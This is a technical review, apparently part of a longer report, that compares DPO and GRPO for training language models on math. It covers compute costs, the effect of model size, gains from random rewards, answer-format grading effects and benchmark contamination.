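### Counting operations

For a model with $N$ parameters, a forward pass takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token, whether the model is reading or writing it. Training also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many, so the total is about $6N$ per token. If every response has $L$ tokens, one prompt requires the following number of operations.

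| Step | Offline DPO, one pair | Online DPO, pair chosen from eight new responses | GRPO, group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate responses | 0 | 16NL | 16NL |
| Run the reference model | 4NL | 4NL | 16NL |
| Train on the responses | 12NL | 12NL | 48NL |
| Total | 16NL | 32NL | 80NL |

GRPO uses 5 times as much compute as offline DPO but only 2.5 times as much as online DPO. For a model with 8 billion parameters and responses of 500 tokens, offline DPO uses 64 trillion operations, online DPO 128 trillion and GRPO 320 trillion.

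The calculation assumes short prompts, equally long responses, a reference model of the same size, one update per batch and a checker that costs almost nothing. It also ignores the extra cost of attention in long responses. Changing these assumptions changes the ratios:

- Without a KL penalty, GRPO doesn't need the reference model, so its cost falls to 64NL. The ratios become 4 and 2.
- A reward model as large as the trained model adds 16NL to both online methods. The ratios become 6 and 2.
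- With groups of two, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO costs 20NL, only 1.25 times as much as offline DPO.

Offline DPO also appears to use little compute because the count leaves out the compute used to generate its data. If the starting model generated eight responses per prompt to create the pairs, the first pass takes as much compute as online DPO. Later passes can reuse the same responses.

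The number of epochs can change which method uses more compute. Mohammadi and colleagues trained DPO for three epochs and GRPO for one, with four responses per problem. By this count, DPO used 48NL operations per problem and GRPO used 40NL. LoRA reduces the computation in the backward pass for both methods. Unless their responses differed greatly in length, the two methods therefore probably used similar amounts of compute, and extra compute is unlikely to explain GRPO's large lead at 7B.

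### Operations and running time

Comparing the two methods' compute by running time can give very different ratios from counting arithmetic operations. A model generates a response one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Training on a finished response uses more of that capacity because the model processes all the tokens at once. Generating a batch of responses may also take as long as generating the longest one.

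In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated responses and 16 did the training. Generation takes a third as many operations per token as training, yet it needed four times as many GPUs. If both groups were equally busy, each training GPU did about 12 times as many operations per hour as each generation GPU.

With that factor applied to the example above, GRPO takes about 16 times as much GPU time as offline DPO instead of 5 times, but only 1.2 times as much as online DPO instead of 2.5 times. These rough figures come from one system that allowed responses of up to 14,000 tokens, and shorter responses or better software would change them. Still, slow generation may help explain why the measured ratio for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, mentioned at the start, was as high as 46.

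Researchers sometimes treat a count of operations as a measure of time. *InfAlign* samples 100 responses per prompt before training to calibrate its rewards, and estimates that this step takes 29% of the training time. The estimate compares 100 forward passes for sampling with 80 epochs of training, each requiring as much computation as three forward passes. Generation takes longer per operation than training, so the actual share of the time could be quite different.

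### What should be equal?

Suppose GRPO makes one pass over 1,000 prompts and samples eight responses to each. The number of preference pairs DPO should get depends on what the researchers decide to match.

| Quantity matched | Offline DPO | Online DPO, pair chosen from eight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
| Rollouts | No limit | 1,000 pairs |
| Operations | 5,000 pairs | 2,500 pairs |
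| GPU time, at the speeds estimated above | 16,000 pairs | 1,230 pairs |

Matching prompts or rollouts is suitable for comparing the losses, and matching GPU time or money for comparing whole recipes. For online DPO, the choice of what to match makes little difference unless researchers match operations. For offline DPO, one matching rule can allow 16 times as many training pairs as another, so a study could favor either method just by choosing the rule. The extra pairs would improve the model less than proportionally, especially if they come from repeated passes over the same data.

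A developer's compute budget also has to cover tuning. At five times the compute per prompt, 27 GRPO runs use as much compute as 135 runs of offline DPO. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 2 points, trying 135 settings instead of 27 would raise the expected best score by about another point. This is a real advantage of training with less compute, but it isn't evidence about which loss is better.

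Balashankar and colleagues compared GRPO with their own method, InfAlign-CTRL, using about the same total number of scored responses for each. InfAlign-CTRL adjusts each reward by comparing the response with samples from the starting model, then trains with PPO. To match the totals, they had GRPO also use 100 samples per prompt and train for only two epochs. GRPO did about as well as InfAlign-CTRL in ordinary comparisons, but worse when each model wrote four responses and the test kept the best one.

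For this comparison, the researchers sampled GRPO's responses from a fixed model throughout, which removed GRPO's usual advantage of fresh data. The amount of training also differed, even though the number of rollouts was equal. If PPO sampled one response per prompt in each of its 80 epochs, it trained on 80 responses per prompt, while GRPO trained on 200. The comparison did not include DPO, but a rollout-matched test of DPO and GRPO would require the same choices.

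### Speed and ceiling

Even with equal compute, the winner may depend on how much compute both methods get. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying this for reinforcement learning on math problems, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They described accuracy $R$ after an amount of compute $C$ with the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

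Here $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example, two methods both start at 20%. The fast method has a ceiling of 50%, a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 500 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 2. The slow method has a ceiling of 60%, a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 2,000 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 1.5.

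| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44% | 30% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 50% | 56% |

A study that stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would find the fast method 14 points ahead, even though the other method can eventually score higher. Khatri and colleagues saw similar reversals in real training runs, where small batches did better early on but larger ones overtook them. Allowing longer responses also slowed early progress but raised final accuracy.

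Other choices changed only the speed. Three ways of normalizing GRPO's advantages, including one that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gave similar results. Whether a choice affects the ceiling can depend on the rest of the recipe. In a setup close to ordinary GRPO, replacing DAPO's loss with a newer one called CISPO raised the ceiling considerably. In the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, both losses reached about the same ceiling, but CISPO reached it faster. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the earlier setup but made little difference to the same 8B model in ScaleRL. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the estimated ceilings, so the 0.09 gain is unlikely to be noise.

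Estimating a ceiling takes a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run when they fitted their curves. That is probably more compute than most of the small studies of DPO and GRPO used in total. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau usually appears far beyond the compute budgets of most researchers. It also fits a simpler curve, in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute. The curve's predictions for math were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but those for coding and planning were less consistent. A small study could use such a curve to compare how fast DPO and GRPO improve, but not to estimate their ceilings.

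Khatri and colleagues did not fit a curve for DPO. Offline DPO might well be a fast method with a low ceiling, because after the first epoch more compute only adds passes over the same pairs, and each pair loses weight as its margin grows. Online DPO doesn't have the same limit on its data, so its ceiling could be closer to GRPO's. Lanchantin and colleagues' results fit this pattern, but they come from a single budget, so they can't separate a difference in speed from a difference in ceiling.

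## Does the winner depend on the base model and its size?

The winner probably depends on the base model and its size, but the evidence so far doesn't show how. Two studies compared DPO and GRPO at several sizes of the same model family on the same math problems, and they found opposite winners at 1.5 billion parameters. The base model also affects how to interpret a GRPO gain. Some models score far higher after GRPO training even when the rewards are random, so GRPO may improve their scores only by bringing out abilities they already had.

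### One codebase, four sizes

The broadest comparison is *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a 2026 preprint by Li. It covers about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Li ran eight methods in one codebase, OXRL, with the same optimizer, batches of eight prompts and three passes through the data. The models trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. DPO used stored synthetic preference pairs. The main version of GRPO, which Li calls SGRPO, sampled four responses per prompt and had no KL penalty.

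| Model and test | DPO | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, GSM8K | 33.97% | 32.45% | −1.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 49.08% | 58.00% | +8.9 |
| 1.5B, MATH | 26.50% | 26.58% | +0.1 |
| 1.5B, average of three general tests | 59.24% | 59.48% | +0.2 |

GRPO was slightly behind DPO on the smallest model and well ahead on the next one, but both differences appeared only on the kind of problem used in training. The two methods tied on the harder MATH problems and on general tests of science and common sense. The difference at 0.5B is also unreliable, because a bug made Li's repeated DPO runs identical at that size.

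Li attributes the change to the 1.5B model solving enough problems to learn from its own correct answers. Before training, the smaller model solved about 20% of GSM8K and the 1.5B model about 31%. If each model had its average success rate on every problem, 42% of groups of four would give no signal for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one. This difference is consistent with Li's explanation, but it seems too small to turn a deficit of 1.5 points into a lead of 8.9.

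Li attributes that lead to online training. But supervised fine-tuning, which is also offline, reached 54.4% on the 1.5B model, 5 points more than DPO. The lead must therefore come partly from something other than online training, such as the DPO loss, its learning rate or the quality of the synthetic pairs. Li did not run online DPO, which would have helped to separate these causes.

The preprint's main finding is that the ranking of methods reverses as models grow. Simple preference optimization (SimPO), a relative of DPO that has no reference model, scored 38.7% at 1.5B, the lowest of the offline methods, and 85.8% at 7B, the highest. The finding doesn't cover GRPO, because Li did not run it at 3B or 7B, where it would have needed two GPUs per run.

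For GRPO at larger sizes, the main evidence is still the study by Mohammadi and colleagues, who also trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on GSM8K. At 1.5B, they found DPO ahead by 31.5% to 25.0%, while Li found GRPO ahead by 58.0% to 49.1%. Both studies used the same model and took their problems from the same source, so size can't explain the disagreement. Li trained all the model's weights and gave GRPO three passes through the data, while Mohammadi and colleagues used LoRA and gave it one pass. Their DPO model also scored about the same as Li's model did before Li trained it, which suggests that their training may have had little effect at this size.

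### Cost and the choice of GRPO version

Li reports that GRPO used 46 times as much compute as DPO at 0.5B, but that figure matches the ratio of running times, 183 minutes to 4. GRPO also ran on two GPUs instead of one, so it used about 90 times as many GPU-hours. At 1.5B, GRPO took 84 minutes and DPO took 20, so GRPO used about 8 times as many GPU-hours. Strangely, GRPO took longer on the smaller model, possibly because that model wrote longer answers. Whatever the reason, the ratio of 46 does not apply to GRPO in general.

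The differences between versions of GRPO were larger than the difference between GRPO and DPO.

| Version | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 20% | About 31% |
| SGRPO (one probability ratio per token) | 32.5% | 58.0% |
| GSPO (one ratio per response) | About 20% | 39.6% |
| CISPO | 0.15% | 5.2% |

If Li had tested only GSPO, the 1.5B comparison would have shown DPO ahead by 9.5 points. Models trained with CISPO lost the ability to answer, and their KL divergence stopped being a valid number during training. Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO worked very well in their large runs, so the failure probably came from Li's settings or code.

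All eight methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the 7B models were trained with LoRA, which developers normally run at a considerably higher rate than full training. Supervised fine-tuning raised the 1.5B model's score by 23 points but the 7B model's by only 0.6. The 7B model already solved 76% of the problems and had less room to improve, but a learning rate too low for LoRA could also have produced the small gain. Li compared LoRA with full training at 3B and concluded that size, not LoRA, caused the reversal in rankings, but that test doesn't show how either would perform at its own best learning rate.

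### Where the answer has to be

A program that grades math answers must first find the answer in the response. With strict matching, an answer counts only if the model writes it in a required format. Flexible extraction also accepts a number elsewhere in the response. Choosing one over the other can change a score by more than any training method does.

| Model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
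| 3B, before training | 10.69% | 62.93% |
| 3B, DPO | 16.45% | 42.91% |
| 3B, supervised fine-tuning | 18.04% | 44.28% |
| 7B, DPO | 83.85% | 84.99% |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.82% | 80.97% |

DPO raised the 3B model's score by 6 points under strict matching but lowered it by 20 points under flexible extraction. Before DPO, the model solved most of the problems but seldom wrote the answer where strict matching required it. DPO partly taught it the format but apparently damaged its arithmetic or reasoning.

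The reversal in rankings at 7B also depends on the grader. SimPO leads DPO by 2 points with strict matching, but with flexible extraction it trails DPO by 4 and ranks fourth of the five methods tested at that size. Li acknowledges that format explains the reversal but still recommends SimPO for large models.

Formatting, rather than unsuitable hyperparameters, may also explain why Mohammadi and colleagues' 3B models scored so low. Their DPO model scored 16.5%, almost the same as Li's DPO model under strict matching, and Li's low score was largely due to formatting. The two studies used different prompts and training data, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Regrading the 3B models' stored answers with a more flexible program would show whether formatting was the cause.

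Li's comparison of the two graders does not include GRPO, so it doesn't show how much of GRPO's 8.9-point lead at 1.5B comes from format. For the offline methods at that size, the two graders' scores differed by no more than 1.5 points. But GRPO's reward may have taught the format more directly than DPO's stored pairs could, as in the audio equalization study.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how large this effect can be in released models. It compared four 7-billion-parameter models, trained on math by reinforcement learning, with their base models on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points with graders copied from public code. Lyu then rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer wherever it appears, and the gain shrank to 4.0 points. By this measure, 82% of the original gain was due to format. Reinforcement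 learning had mostly taught the models to put their answers in a box, which the public graders check first. Lyu also had other language models read a sample of the responses, and this check attributed 77% of the gain to format.

The format effect doesn't appear everywhere. On free-form math problems, both the base models and the trained models boxed nearly all their answers, and the effect almost disappeared with graders that read only the box. It was also nearly absent in a pair of 32B models trained with another recipe. Lyu did not test DPO, but the method works on stored outputs, so adding it to a comparison of DPO and GRPO would take very little work.

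### Large gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the correct reward with increasingly useless ones and keeping everything else the same. The model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems before training.

| Response earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
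| its answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains anything in an answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, but they did much less for other models. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when the reward was correct. Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with random or wrong rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with wrong labels, but not clearly with random rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that train with very little supervision. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others.

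Much of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from the model writing Python code more often, which it already did in 65% of its solutions before training. It could not run the code, so it generated the predicted output itself. Solutions with code were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. After training with random rewards, the model used code in about 96% of its solutions. If the accuracy of each type had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, or half the gain. The model also became less repetitive, which may account for some of the rest.

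Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect without any training, raising its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by almost 22 points. Even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the base-model scores reported in *Spurious Rewards* and several other papers with official or standardized results. They argue that the papers underestimated the models before training, which would make the later gains look larger.

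### Why a random reward can help

A random reward is unrelated to correctness, so its pushes toward and away from each response should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping prevents them from canceling completely. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can't be pushed further down once it falls below 0.72, but clipping never stops an upward push, because the limit would be 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.05 has limits in both directions, at 0.04 and 0.06. Over many updates, the model should therefore drift toward whatever it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math means code. The original version of the paper left the mechanism largely open. In the abstract of the 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect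 any real improvement in ability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and got different results. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the rest of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This calculation is less convincing than their experiment, because the larger part is random and mostly cancels over thousands of responses, while any small, consistent bias from clipping adds up. If the bias were one-seventeenth the typical size of the random part, its total would match the random part's total after about 300 independent responses, and a single batch in their training had 2,048.

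Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because fewer of their responses are wrong, so random rewards do less damage. They support this with two results. A distilled Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 updates of training without clipping before it collapsed, and the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less than the 7B version. Their formula for the average damage is $n_c(G - n_c)/G$, where $n_c$ is the number of correct responses in a group of $G$. For a group of 16, the damage is 4 when eight responses are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are, but it is also 1.75 when only two are correct. At any accuracy, the damage exactly cancels the signal that correct rewards would have given, leaving an average signal of zero. The formula may therefore explain why training disturbs a strong model less, but not why the model improves.

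A third explanation is that Qwen models had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on newly generated arithmetic only when the rewards were correct. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of errors in automatic rewards, lists all three explanations and leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

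### The same family at different stages

Newer results suggest that a model family doesn't always respond to random rewards in the same way. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random or wrong rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle but not on the others tested. That model almost never wrote code, so the code-writing habit found in Qwen can't have caused the improvement.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its development. The task was newly generated arithmetic, so the model could not have memorized the problems.

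| Stage of the starting model | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | Low | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Just after the switch to curated data | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 |

The runs behind the last figure varied widely. Four of the eight runs with random rewards produced the whole gain, reaching between 59% and 78%. Across twelve versions of the model from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 27, and exceeded 10 points in only three.

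A version's starting accuracy predicted poorly how much training could improve it. Two versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the last two versions in the table on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Chen and colleagues had explained the gains by how many of the sampled responses are correct, but that number was the same for both versions here.

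The model could improve even without seeing a problem. When the researchers replaced the question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, one version rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, it never exceeded 23%. The instruction also specified how to write the final answer, so part of the gain may come from formatting that strict graders reward. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only have learned to produce its existing answers more reliably.

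For chat, model family seems to matter less in the choice between DPO and GRPO. Sinha and colleagues found the two nearly level in all three families they tested. Family mattered much more for ORPO, which severely lowered the Llama model's chat score. It lowered the average score by 1.9 points out of 10 on Qwen but by only 0.1 on SmolLM.

### Adding a random-reward control

If GRPO beats DPO on a Qwen model, that result alone doesn't show whether GRPO made better use of the reward. A random-reward control, which repeats the GRPO run with coin flips in place of rewards, helps show how much of GRPO's gain depends on the reward being correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, so the correct rewards added only 7.7 points.

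DPO needs its own control, in which a coin flip decides which response in each pair counts as preferred. There is reason to expect a different result from GRPO's. For a pair with margin $\Delta$, the average DPO loss under random labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With random labels, the average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 2.02 at a margin of 4. If the pairs are new at every update, random labels therefore pull the model back toward its reference on average. GRPO without a KL penalty lacks this pull, and if clipping does favor responses the model already tends to produce, it pushes the model away from the reference. In offline DPO, each stored pair keeps its random label, so the model can memorize the labels over several passes.

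Here is an invented example of what the controls could reveal.

| | Gain with correct signal | Gain with random signal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| DPO | 15 | 1 | 14 |

GRPO produces the better model by 5 points, which is what matters to a developer. But information about which answers were correct improved the DPO model more. The Python sentence suggests that a better prompt might provide most of GRPO's extra gain, which could make DPO with that prompt the better choice. The subtraction is only approximate, because correct rewards may bring out the same habits as random ones, and the two effects may not be additive.

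Neither Li nor Mohammadi and colleagues ran such a control, and both used only Qwen models. This effect could therefore account for much of GRPO's lead, which was 8.9 points in one study and 28.5 in the other. It is less likely to have influenced the near tie that Lanchantin and colleagues found on math, because they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which in *Spurious Rewards* improved only when the reward was informative.

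A control needs more than one run with random rewards. Half of the runs that Mao and colleagues started from the most responsive version of OLMo-2 showed no large gain, so a researcher who ran the control once could easily have concluded that random rewards do nothing.

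## Could contaminated math benchmarks favor one method?

Contamination could favor either method, depending on when the test problems entered the training data. If the base model memorized them in pretraining, GRPO may gain more than offline DPO, because GRPO rewards answers that the model recalls. If they were in the data used after pretraining, offline DPO may gain more, because its pairs contain worked solutions. Both claims are inferences, since none of the studies cited here compared the two methods on contaminated training data.

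### Completing a test problem

Developers seldom publish all their pretraining data, so researchers usually have to infer contamination from a model's behavior. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave models the first part of a test problem to complete. In one example from MATH-500, the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

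The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly when given the first 60%. AMC and AIME are American math competitions.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
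| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, released after Qwen2.5, the two models got only 2% and 1% right.

The comparison with Llama matters because some problems' endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama completed three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems exactly, although Meta released the model before that exam took place. A high completion rate is therefore good evidence of memorization only when much of the problem is missing and a similar model fails. A low rate doesn't prove a test is uncontaminated, since a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

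The paper did not run this test on GSM8K, which Mohammadi and colleagues, Li, and Zeng and Huang all used to compare DPO with GRPO. However, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that GSM8K is widely acknowledged to have leaked into pretraining data.

### Training on new arithmetic problems

If Qwen's gains from random rewards came from memorized answers, they should disappear on problems the model has never seen. To test this, *Reasoning or Memorization?* generated random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on either 700 five-step or 700 ten-step problems, and kept 300 of each for validation.

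The correct answers were often long decimals, so a right-or-wrong reward would nearly always have been zero. The researchers gave partial credit instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 90 earns 0.45.

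With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the starting model's highest reward from 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step problems, and these gains faded on ten-step problems. Inverting the reward made performance collapse.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that contamination, not strong math ability, explains why random rewards help Qwen on MATH-500. The completion test is convincing evidence that Qwen2.5 memorized many of those problems, but the arithmetic test doesn't show that memory caused the gains. Its long calculations are new to the model, but they also differ from MATH-500 problems in demanding precise arithmetic and leaving little room for a better approach. Mao and colleagues found that random rewards sometimes produced large gains for OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic, so a model can make such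 gains without having memorized the problems.

Formatting may also explain some of the MATH-500 result. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when the researchers wrapped each question in the official chat template. Much of its apparent gain from training only restored the score it could already reach without the template.

### How much of the gain depends on memory?

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the completion test and found the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. They then looked for the source of the gains inside a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on spurious rewards. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the model assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but became worse at predicting the text as a whole, while Llama became worse at predicting both.

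To measure the role of memory, Yan and colleagues took 128 MATH-500 questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterward. A probe on the model's activations flagged 79 of them as likely to involve memorized answers. On those questions, the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons they had linked to recall, and the model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers. The probe flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the scores on those tests didn't change.

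This experiment ties about 15% of the new correct answers to those neurons. Memory could account for more, since Yan and colleagues think other layers store part of it. But they assumed much of what they were trying to show, because they treated every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked. They applied this rule even to Minerva Math, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of that benchmark's problems in the earlier test. The model may have answered some of those questions correctly because it learned to format its answers or reason better.

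### Contamination is harder to detect after GRPO

Many contamination detectors flag problems on which the model is unusually confident. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on test problems, then trained it with GRPO on clean ones. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a problem from the training data above one the model hasn't seen, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best detector's score fell from 0.89 to 0.80 after GRPO, and several others approached 0.5 with longer training.

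However, the contaminated model kept its advantage. It averaged 45.6% on six tests after GRPO, compared with 40.5% for a model fine-tuned on clean data and given the same kind of GRPO training. A finished GRPO model can therefore look clean while its scores are still too high. Researchers comparing it with a DPO model should check the shared base model for contamination before training either one.

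Tao and colleagues developed a detector for problems that a model saw during reinforcement learning. It prompts the model for an answer, then for a different solution, and compares how the model's uncertainty varies from token to token in the two responses. High similarity suggests that the model is repeating its first solution, probably because it trained on the problem. The detector averaged 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while five older ones averaged between 0.44 and 0.59. The AIME results are imprecise because each exam supplied only 15 seen and 15 unseen problems, which gives a score of 0.72 a standard error of about 0.09.

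The same detector scored 0.62 on a model trained with DPO and 0.61 on one trained with GRPO. The scores came from separate experiments with different models and data, so they are weak evidence about whether contamination is harder to detect after one method than the other. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how a model's internal representations change from layer to layer, and reports better detection than methods that use only the model's outputs.

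### Why contamination may not affect both methods equally

If a share $c$ of the test problems is memorized, the gap between two methods is

$$\text{gap} = c \times (\text{gap on memorized problems}) + (1-c) \times (\text{gap on new problems})$$

Suppose a model has memorized 40% of the problems on a test. It answers 90% of those correctly after GRPO and 75% after DPO, and it answers 50% of the new problems correctly after either method. GRPO then leads by 6 points overall without being any better at solving new problems. It would also lead by 6 points if the two versions did equally well on the memorized problems and GRPO were 10 points better on the new ones. Distinguishing these cases requires scoring the memorized and new problems separately.

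GRPO could gain more than DPO from memorized problems because it trains on the model's own responses. If the model recalls a correct solution in two of eight attempts, GRPO makes both responses more likely. Offline DPO with pairs written by another model doesn't train on those attempts, so it strengthens the recalled solution only if the preferred response happens to be similar. Online DPO uses the model's own responses, so it should reinforce recall much as GRPO does. Any such bias would come mainly from the source of the responses, not from the loss.

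This direct effect also occurs only if GRPO's training prompts include the memorized problems. On test problems outside that set, GRPO would have to strengthen the model's general tendency to recall answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that clipping does this by favoring tokens that already have a high probability, but Chen and colleagues' experiments without clipping cast doubt on that mechanism.

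Test problems in post-training data might have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues put half of the questions from six tests into either the supervised fine-tuning data or the GRPO prompts. The fine-tuning data included a worked solution to each question from a stronger model, while GRPO gave the model the question and rewarded its own attempts. The table gives average accuracy on the six tests.

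| Training | Test questions included in | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | Neither stage | 38.4% | 33.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning | 47.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | Neither stage | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | GRPO | 39.7% | 37.6% |

Worked solutions to test questions raised the averages by 8.8 and 7.4 points. Including the questions in GRPO lowered Qwen's average by 0.8 points and raised Llama's by 2.2, but Wang and colleagues found no significant effect. The GRPO runs were short, so longer training might have made a difference.

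Like a fine-tuning example, a preference pair contains a full solution, so test problems in a public preference dataset could inflate DPO's score more than they would inflate GRPO's. The effect may be smaller than in fine-tuning, since DPO can lower its loss without making the preferred response more likely. Wang and colleagues did not train a model with DPO, so this remains untested.

The existing comparisons give only hints about the size of either bias. In Li's study, GRPO led DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K at 1.5B, but by only 0.1 on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. If GRPO had broadly strengthened recall, it would probably have had a clearer lead on MATH too. But *Reasoning or Memorization?* ran the completion test on 7B models, and smaller ones like Li's may have memorized less. Lanchantin and colleagues found a near tie on Math500, which memorization is also unlikely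 to explain, because they used a Llama model and models from that family could complete few of the problems.

### From AIME 2024 to AIME 2025

Comparing scores on an old exam and a new one is another way to look for contamination. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested published models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and averaged ten runs for each. The indented models are reinforcement-learning versions of the model above them.

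| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% | 8.7% | 12.0 |
| – SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7% | 10.7% | 12.0 |
| – Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 19.2 |
| – LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% | 22.3% | 6.4 |
| – DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 6.7 |
| OpenThinker2 (supervised fine-tuning) | 53.0% | 41.0% | 12.0 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting and that supervised fine-tuning generalizes better. But they also call AIME 2025 more challenging, and a harder exam would lower scores even without contamination. Scores dropped by 12 points both for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning and for OpenThinker2 after supervised fine-tuning.

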